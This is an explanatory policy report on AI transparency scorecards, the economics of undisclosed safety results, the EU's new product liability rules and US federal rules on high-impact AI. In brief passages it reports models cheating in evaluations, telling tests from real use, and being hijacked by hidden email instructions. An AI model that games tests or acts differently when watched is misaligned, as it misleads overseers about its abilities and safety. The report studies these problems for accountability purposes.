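*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat its risk tests.

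Average scores rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. The rise partly reflected real gains in disclosure, because developers used their 2024 reports to publish information on about 17 indicators each that they had never made public before. The fall is harder to interpret because the group of companies changed. Five developers left the index and four joined, and the newcomers averaged only about 22 points. Among the nine companies rated in both years, the average fell by about six points, compared with 17 for the full index. Part of that smaller drop reflects stricter criteria. In earlier editions, for instance, a company could get credit for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation".

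Comparing one company's answers on the same subject from year to year gives better evidence of changed conduct. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it didn't name one. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Participation also fell, from 14 of the 19 developers contacted to seven of 23. IBM, however, raised its score from 64 to 95 on a harder test. Some important developers did become more secretive, but by less than one would think from the headline. The index covered five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

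The third scorecard grades safety practices as well as openness. For the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They had public evidence up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. Failing to answer the survey counts against a company on one indicator, but the index has no other fixed rule for missing evidence, and the experts disagreed about how to treat it. On governance, some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

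For risk assessment, which includes safety testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, largely because they had published almost nothing to assess. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests.

Five of eight companies took part in the survey for the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In summer 2026, five of nine did, and xAI had stopped answering. Overall grades fell for four of the eight returning companies and rose only for Meta. Changed criteria are a weaker explanation here, since 35 of the 37 indicators were the same. But scoring changes could still have affected the grades, because the two new indicators cover safety incidents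 and military use, the panel gained a member, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. A grade can also fall if the company behaves worse but discloses just as much.

### Why silence should be bad news

The case for treating a blank on a scorecard as a bad result comes from the economists Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version of the unravelling argument in 1981. Suppose five developers have tested their agents and got safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each can publish its score or say nothing, but can't lie. Buyers pay more for a safer agent.

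If buyers first assume that a silent developer's agent is average, they treat it as a 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The developers with a 4 and a 5 then publish their scores, because those are higher than buyers assume. The remaining scores are 1, 2 and 3, so buyers now expect a 2 from a silent developer, and the developer with a 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers know that a silent developer has a 1.

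If counting silence against developers were enough to make them publish their safety scores, nobody would need a disclosure law. But it works only if publishing is cheap, buyers can check what they read and understand why silence suggests a bad score, and everyone knows that each developer has a score. The last condition is the least realistic for AI agents, since a silent developer may never have tested its agent.

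In Dye's (1985) model in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, as in Shin's, a company with bad news can pretend to have no information, because outsiders can't tell whether it has any. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having tested. An untested agent is still worth 3 on average, which raises the average value of the silent group. Buyers value a silent agent at about 2.6, so developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and only those with a 3 or more publish. If 90% of developers have tested, the value of a silent agent drops to about 1.7. The developer with a 2 then publishes, and only the developer with a 1 stays silent. Jung and Kwon (1988) showed more generally that companies disclose worse news as outsiders become more confident that they have news to disclose.

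### How much a blank reveals

The same reasoning applies to the purchasing agent. As before, 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe. Suppose that tests are perfect, developers publish only good results, and developers with unsafe agents are as likely to test as the rest.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe and developers publish only passing results. If 80% of developers test, 720 safe agents get a published pass. The other 280 have no published result, because 80 failed and 200 were never tested. Of the untested agents, 20 are unsafe, so 100 of the 280, or 36%, are unsafe. If only 20% of developers test, 180 safe agents get a published pass and 820 agents have no published result. The same 100 unsafe agents are only 12% of that larger group. When a share t of developers test, the chance that an agent with no published result is unsafe is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t).

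| Share of developers that test | Silent agents | Chance that a silent agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20% | 820 | 12% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% |
| 80% | 280 | 36% |
| 95% | 145 | 69% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

Silence is therefore a sign of danger only where people can expect developers to test. With no limit on payments, the company should run the agent only if the risk is below 5%, so it should refuse an agent whose developer is silent, whichever row applies. With a cap on payments and a clerk approving large ones, the threshold is about 14%. The company can then accept such an agent if 20% of developers test but not if 80% do, and the decision changes when a third test.

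We can't tell from the AI Agent Index which row applies. Developers disclosed internal safety results for five of its 30 agents. Under the assumptions above, this could mean that fewer than one in five developers test and 10% of agents are unsafe, or that every developer tests and 25 of the 30 agents failed. The first is much more plausible, but both would leave 25 blanks.

A buyer can interpret silence better by looking at the individual developer. Staufer and colleagues found that half of the agents came with a reference to a published safety framework, a document describing how a company will manage risks. If a company has promised tests, or published them for its last three agents, its silence about the fourth is alarming. For a new start-up, silence might only mean that it hasn't tested. A legal duty to test would make silence much more informative, because a developer could no longer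 plausibly claim to have no results.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. Suppose 80% of developers test and 40% of the unsafe agents they test pass. Then 4% of agents with a published pass are unsafe, and the unsafe share of agents with no published result falls from 36% with perfect tests to 27%. Flawed tests therefore narrow the gap in risk between the two groups.

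### How people read silence

People tend to judge silence too generously, even when it should be damning. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. One participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, and the first participant earned more for a higher one.

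In theory, only people with a 1 should stay silent, and guessers should treat silence as a 1. But participants reported high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many guessers who heard nothing guessed too high. The people withholding numbers generally predicted this correctly, so their silence was a sensible strategy. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly found out what the hidden numbers had been. Buyers of AI agents rarely get such feedback, because an agent with a hidden flaw might work well for years before someone exploits the flaw.

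Something similar happens with films. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films, a few of which the studios had withheld from critics until release. These films were usually worse than average, yet withholding them raised American box-office revenue by 10–30%. Apparently, some filmgoers didn't realise that a lack of reviews suggested a bad film.

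Restaurants are a cleaner test of disclosure, because inspectors visit them all and everyone knows that a grade exists. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2018) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose. But among those with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, possibly because they thought their reputations were already good enough. A scorecard that treated every missing grade as a failure would have wrongly failed these top restaurants.

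The best-known evidence that public grades change behaviour has not held up well. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the fall in illness with better data and found the same apparent effect in other southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the region shortly before the cards were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards.

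The re-examination removes the main evidence that the grades made anyone healthier, though it doesn't rule out an effect on kitchens. Higher scores alone could just mean that inspectors became more lenient. The AI indexes have the same weakness. They can show that developers published more after being rated, as they did in 2024, but not that their agents became safer.

These studies do support one feature of scorecards. Most buyers would otherwise never notice that a developer had published no test results, but a row of blanks beside a competitor's full row makes the omission hard to miss.

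### Paperwork, penalties and private evidence

Critics can fairly say that scorecards reward paperwork. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the same point for publishing alarming results as for publishing reassuring ones. After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies gained about ten points on average by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. AI21 Labs gained 19, though its model can't have become much safer in that time.

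Still, the extra paperwork included information that outsiders can use, whatever the company's motive for publishing it, and that is all the burden of production requires. But the total does not measure safety. About a third of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and water, so someone choosing a purchasing agent should ignore IBM's total of 95 and look at the entries on risk. Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators provide even less evidence of safety. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

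Companies that test and disclose more can also give their critics more material. OpenAI was the only company in the institute's index to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the report criticised it for that. Its competitors might have done the same or worse without disclosing it. The AI Agent Index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, two of the best documented. Counting incidents alone would favour agents that nobody had examined.

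OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, so its openness doesn't seem to have hurt it much overall. If a scorecard marked companies down heavily for bad results, some would have a reason not to test at all, like the chemical companies that preferred not to know. A scorecard can limit this problem by giving credit for running and publishing a test whatever the result, and reporting the result separately.

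Scorecards also miss evidence that companies keep private, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Language can also be an obstacle, although they had Chinese speakers check the entries on Chinese agents. Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that details of its computing could reveal trade secrets. But a summary of safety results rarely reveals that much. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point for measures that protect models from theft, even though secrecy has an obvious purpose there.

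Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct misleading blanks, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. That makes the remaining blanks somewhat more suspicious, though busy staff may have ignored an email from academics. A developer that won't publish its results could still show them to a regulator, or to evaluators working inside the company, so a blank in a regulator's file would be stronger evidence than one on a public scorecard.

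### Testing without the developer's help

If outsiders test agents themselves, a developer can't improve the results by keeping quiet. The results can also distinguish between two products from the same company, whereas the Future of Life Institute gives each company a single grade for risk assessment.

One thing to test for is cheating, in which a model completes a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Cheating can cause harm in real use, and it also undermines the test, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks. An outside tester therefore has to examine how an agent got its answers, not just count how many were right.

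Outside tests also have gaps. Without special access, a tester can't examine a model before release or see what a company found internally. Developers can also train their models to do well on familiar scenarios and may threaten testers with legal action for breaking the terms of use. One indicator in the transparency index is whether a company discloses its policy on suing researchers who test in good faith.

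A low rate of cheating in a tester's scenarios also doesn't show how often an agent would pay a forged invoice. To find out, the company in the purchasing example could mix forged invoices with real ones, run the agent on a copy of its accounts, and count how many of the forged ones it pays. The company would learn something about its own risk even if the developer published no results.

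## Compensation after an injury: the European Union's product liability rules

A buyer can test an agent before relying on it, but a person whom an agent has already harmed needs to know what it did at a particular moment, and often only the developer has that record. The EU rewrote its liability law partly to deal with this problem. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that companies first place on the market or put into use after December 8, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud.

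Both laws impose strict liability, meaning that a manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, including facts that a developer's files are most likely to reveal.

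### Disclosure and presumptions

The new law helps the injured person (the claimant) get evidence from the developer. If the claimant offers enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the developer to present that evidence in an understandable form, rather than as raw logs.

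The other help is a set of rebuttable presumptions. The directive lets defendants rebut all of them but doesn't specify how, so the last column gives the most natural responses:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the developer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | Prove in some other way that the agent was safe |
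| The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Show that it met the rule, or was just as safe without meeting it |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Show that the use was unforeseeable, or that something else failed |
| The agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Show that something else caused the damage |
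| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty, or offer a likelier explanation |

The last presumption probably matters most for AI. The preamble to the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists machine learning among the things that can make proof too difficult. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

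How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. Many European courts require a high degree of probability in ordinary civil cases. A German judge who is 60% sure that a defect caused the damage would normally rule against the claimant. With the presumption, the claimant should win, assuming that "likely" means more likely than not, which the directive doesn't settle. Irish judges already decide civil cases on whether a claim is more likely than not, so the presumption changes less there.

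European judges had begun to ease the burden under the old law. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 the court held that judges could treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 it let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could matter a lot for software because everyone on the same version of an agent runs the same code, so once one claimant proves a defect in it, the next may not have to.

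### A claim for deleted photographs

Suppose a woman in Germany pays for an agent that manages her laptop and home devices. She asks it to remove duplicate photographs. It deletes 30,000 family photographs and empties her online backup. A recovery firm charges her €2,400 to get most of the photographs back. The developer's servers hold a log of her instructions and the agent's commands.

Under the 1985 rules, her claim would almost certainly fail. The old directive didn't cover lost data. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung*. She might still have sued for breach of contract. If the agent had instead closed a motorised garage door on her hand, the old rules would have covered the injury, but she would have had to prove the defect, and the directive gave her no right to see the log.

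Under the new rules, a user who lost files starts with her receipt, a screenshot of her request to the agent and the recovery firm's report. These should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to produce the agent's log from that afternoon. If the developer has the log and refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Lost files are a typical result of such a defect, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the loss. The developer can still win, but it would have to prove that the agent worked properly without producing the log, which is the best evidence of what the agent did.

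If the developer produces the log, she probably loses if it shows that she told the agent to delete everything, and she should win if it shows that she told it to delete only duplicates. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, because it controls the updates. It also can't reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in a defective agent. It might owe less if she was careless, for instance by not installing a security update.

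She would get the €2,400. Any payment for the distress of losing the remaining photographs would depend on German law. She would get nothing for the data if a free backup had survived, or if she had also used the photographs for work. She could claim medical costs and lost earnings for the injured hand, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it.

| Issue | 1985 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
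| Is the agent a product? | Disputed | Yes |
| Can she claim for the photographs? | No | Yes, if she used them only privately |
| Can she claim for the hand? | Yes | Yes |
| What if the developer withholds the log? | Depends on national procedure | The court presumes a defect |
| What if an update caused the defect? | The developer may escape liability | The developer is liable while it controls updates |

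### When the log no longer exists

Suppose the developer routinely deletes logs after 30 days and the woman complains on day 45. The court can order the developer to disclose only evidence at its disposal, which a deleted log arguably isn't. The presumption that applies when a developer fails to disclose evidence may therefore not help her.

She could still benefit from a presumption of defect if the law required the agent to keep a log and it had no logging function, because the EU's product liability rules treat that as a breach of safety rules. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, but an agent that tidies photographs probably isn't one. If it isn't, she would have to argue that the malfunction was obvious, or that proof was excessively difficult and a defect was likely.

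Courts have for centuries held missing evidence against the party responsible for its absence, which is called drawing an adverse inference. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

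American federal courts now have a narrower rule for electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit it could foresee are lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records can't be replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case on that ground, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. In Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, which Epic won in 2023, the judge found that Google had let employees' chats disappear when it should have kept them, and told jurors they could infer that the messages would have hurt Google.

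The European presumption is tougher on a developer that has the log and refuses to produce it, because the claimant doesn't need to prove a motive. American judges can also treat facts as established against a party that disobeys a disclosure order, but they don't have to. The American system gives plaintiffs wider powers to search for evidence, though *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how long that can take. Neither system does much about logs that a developer routinely deleted before it had reason to expect a claim. Some national laws in Europe penalise deliberate destruction. A German court, for example, can accept one side's account of a document that the other side destroyed to keep it out of the case.

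The standard of proof can affect how long developers choose to keep logs. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims, and complete logs would show that a defect was to blame in 60 of them. A developer with logs pays 60 claims. Without logs, each claim looks 60% likely to be valid. A court that requires a high probability of a defect would reject all 100, while a court that requires only that a defect be likely would accept them all. The easier standard therefore gives this developer a reason to keep logs. But if a defect was to blame in only 40 cases, a developer with logs pays 40 claims, and one without logs pays nothing under either standard. Requiring developers to keep logs for a minimum period would address this incentive to discard them more reliably than a presumption would.

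### Who pays, and for what

The woman can sue the developer, any company that sold the agent under its own name, and the maker of a defective component, such as the agent's model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify anyone in the EU to sue, the distributor becomes liable unless it names a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

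A deployer that only uses someone else's agent isn't on the list. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser doesn't become a manufacturer, although existing law still holds her responsible for mistakes in the letters.

A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own business, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it to use. A modification is normally substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Letting the purchasing agent drive forklifts in the warehouse would probably count as a substantial modification, but connecting it to a second bank account probably wouldn't.

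The supplier who loses money to a forged invoice gets nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and violations of privacy don't qualify on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan's terms leave an agent's losses with the client. The ban on excluding liability doesn't affect such terms, because the directive creates no liability for those losses. The directive therefore doesn't cover financial loss, the most likely harm from agents that mostly make payments and bookings.

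### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a developer can also avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer itself knew. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer couldn't reasonably be expected to know about.

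This largely removes the advantage that Wagner's chemical companies got from not testing. A developer that never checked whether hidden instructions in an email could hijack its agent can't claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, because researchers have published ways to look for it. If the developer can still update the agent after launch, it has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable for the whole time the agent was under its control, not only at launch.

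The defence does less to encourage research into dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect. If a developer pays to invent a test for such a danger and then publishes it, the whole industry, including that developer, loses the defence for defects that the test would reveal. Keeping the test secret is also risky, since a court could order the developer to disclose it.

It is less clear how the defence applies to an agent that makes rare, unpredictable mistakes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar question in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The court rejected the defence because bottlers knew that bottles could explode, even if they couldn't find the crack in this one. By that reasoning, a developer that knows its agent occasionally deletes the wrong files couldn't use the defence by arguing that it couldn't predict when this would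 happen.

Countries can drop the defence, within limits. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, report that most national drafts keep it, but that Finland, which has long excluded it, will continue to do so.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on someone's fault, including a deployer's. These claims can cover losses that the product rules leave out. According to the proposal's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, victims may find it nearly impossible to prove that a person's careless act caused the damage when an AI system comes between the two. A document from the Council of the EU adds that even identifying who is liable may be prohibitively expensive.

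The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume carelessness if the defendant refused. Once a victim established carelessness, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's output. For example, a job applicant rejected by a hiring system because of her ethnicity could have used these rules, though she can't use the product liability rules.

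The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal for AI liability rules because it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Victims therefore have to rely on national fault rules, which differ between countries and mostly predate AI agents.

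Break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026 revived the argument. The product rules may not help victims of such break-ins. A developer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the agent on the market or put it into service, and companies can't claim under the rules at all. In October the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the AI Act sufficient. But while the Act lets regulators fine a company, it doesn't give the company's victims a right to compensation.

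### Weak claims, trade secrets and national differences

Businesses object that the new product rules invite speculative lawsuits. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes the presumptions as claimant-friendly, and Covington (2025), another law firm, expects more claims. Companies also fear having to reveal trade secrets, and a claimant could exploit the cost of disclosure. If the woman's €2,400 claim forced the developer to spend €20,000 compiling evidence, the developer would save money by paying her even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

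The directive addresses each objection. A claimant needs plausible evidence before a court can order disclosure, and the court must refuse requests that are disproportionate or amount to a general search. Judges can redact documents and limit who attends hearings. The developer can also request the claimant's evidence and rebut every presumption. These protections seem adequate for a single small claim, if judges use them. With 10,000 similar claims, €24 million would be at stake and the same €20,000 would be easy to justify.

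*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. Documentation won't excuse a defective agent under strict liability, but a developer needs good records to rebut a presumption.

How national courts will apply the directive is less settled. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties" in their draft laws, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to seek out the countries with the most favourable rules, but doubt that the directive permits this difference. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that courts will also have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

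The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September, and Germany published its law on October 27. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills before parliament in September, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. As of December 4, Austria had no government bill. EU directives generally don't bind private companies until a country adopts them, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law, or sue the government for being late.

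## Government agencies that must stop using AI they cannot vouch for

The American government requires its own agencies to stop using AI for certain risky purposes if they can't document a set of safeguards. The European product rules, by contrast, mostly don't apply to deployers that only use someone else's AI.

In 2024, under the Biden administration, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). From December 2024, according to Just Security, agencies had to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety and stop using any that they couldn't bring into compliance. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*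 (M-25-21), which kept most of the safeguards and set a new compliance deadline of April 3, 2026. The new memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its safeguards.

### Presumption, rebuttal and safeguards

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as civil rights, access to jobs and public services, or health and safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud, moving robots that could badly injure someone, and screening applicants for federal jobs.

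An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. One of its officials explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary. The chief AI officer can later reverse the decision, and OMB can ask to see it.

An agency must test AI before deploying it for a high-impact use, and must write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for harm, train its operators, provide human oversight, and collect feedback. People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

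Agencies must end any high-impact use of AI that lacks the safeguards, with two exceptions. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are also exempt, though the memo doesn't put a number on either limit.

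As written, the memo is about as strict as drug law. But the FDA judges other people's products, while under the memo the agency that wants to use the AI also decides whether its own evidence is sufficient. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so it gives a rejected job applicant no grounds to sue an agency that skipped a test.

### A résumé screener at ICE

In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review and score job applicants' résumés. Hiring is on OMB's list, and ICE accepted the high-impact label. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the agency was still working on the pre-deployment tests, the impact assessment, the independent review and the monitoring plan. M-25-21 allowed ICE to use the tool before finishing this work because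 the deadline was still about two months away.

ICE could have finished the safeguards, obtained a waiver or cut the project back to a real pilot. It could also have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that recruiters read the résumés and made their own decisions. Otherwise it had to switch the screener off by April 3.

DHS published no update at the deadline. Its July update listed the screener as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The rule may have led ICE to drop the tool, or ICE may have had another reason. NBC News had reported in January that an error in an AI screening tool sent untrained ICE recruits to offices, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. The public also can't tell whether the screener kept scoring applicants after April 3.

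### What happened at the deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and DHS 55. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data, gives the status of each safeguard for all 445:

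| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

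These figures probably make agencies look worse than they were. They include systems that agencies hadn't deployed yet, and a blank doesn't mean nobody did the work. The VA probably left many of the blanks, because it added these fields to its own inventory only around the deadline.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The VA had filled in the inventory fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no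 updates.

Missing the April 3 deadline had no visible consequences. Immigration officers had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. In January ICE still had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for it. FedScoop described the app as still in use after the deadline.

Nobody has published a government-wide count of waivers, or of uses that agencies ended because of the rule. The inventories list 314 retired uses, but these cover every level of risk, and many had nothing to do with the deadline. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, so there are none to count, and agencies that weren't ready were late. One of the few known waivers exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Energy Department doesn't class the tool as high-impact. OMB should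 have the full list, since agencies have to report every waiver to it.

Even the agencies' AI inventories are unreliable. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' earlier inventories. In January 2026, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then disclosed in July that the tool had been running since June 2025. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) came out before the deadline, so it can't show whether agencies complied.

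### Do agencies relabel their way out?

The easiest way for an agency to deal with the burden is to argue that it doesn't apply. Agencies did this for 110 uses on OMB's list, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. DHS relied heavily on this argument, and in January it had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 for which it had rebutted the presumption that they were high-impact. One of the 46 was a Palantir tool that pulls information from records for deportation officers. DHS argued that the tool only produces tidied-up addresses, which aren't a principal basis for any decision.

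HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that none of the four uses HHS had flagged in 2024 kept an equivalent label. In July, DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason. It also deleted what it had written about the safeguards, which left the public with less evidence than before.

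Across the government, though, most labels stayed the same after the change of administration. Brookings matched uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those flagged in 2024, or 85%, were still flagged in 2025. Agencies removed the flag from 32 uses and added it to eight. The total number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The share fell partly because NASA added about 400 uses, mostly in research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

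Agencies haven't relabelled everything, but a department can avoid the safeguards with a sentence or two of justification. The weak point is the phrase "principal basis", which excludes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision, even though OMB's own description of AI risks includes them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would close the gap, but it would also cover many harmless uses, leaving staff less time to review the dangerous ones.

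In August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, tried to clarify the phrase for hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that even AI that scores applicants is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole application, can trace how the AI reached the score, and justifies the decision from the record. The use is high-impact if officials just approve what the AI produces. ICE might have been able to keep its screener by arguing that its officials met these conditions.

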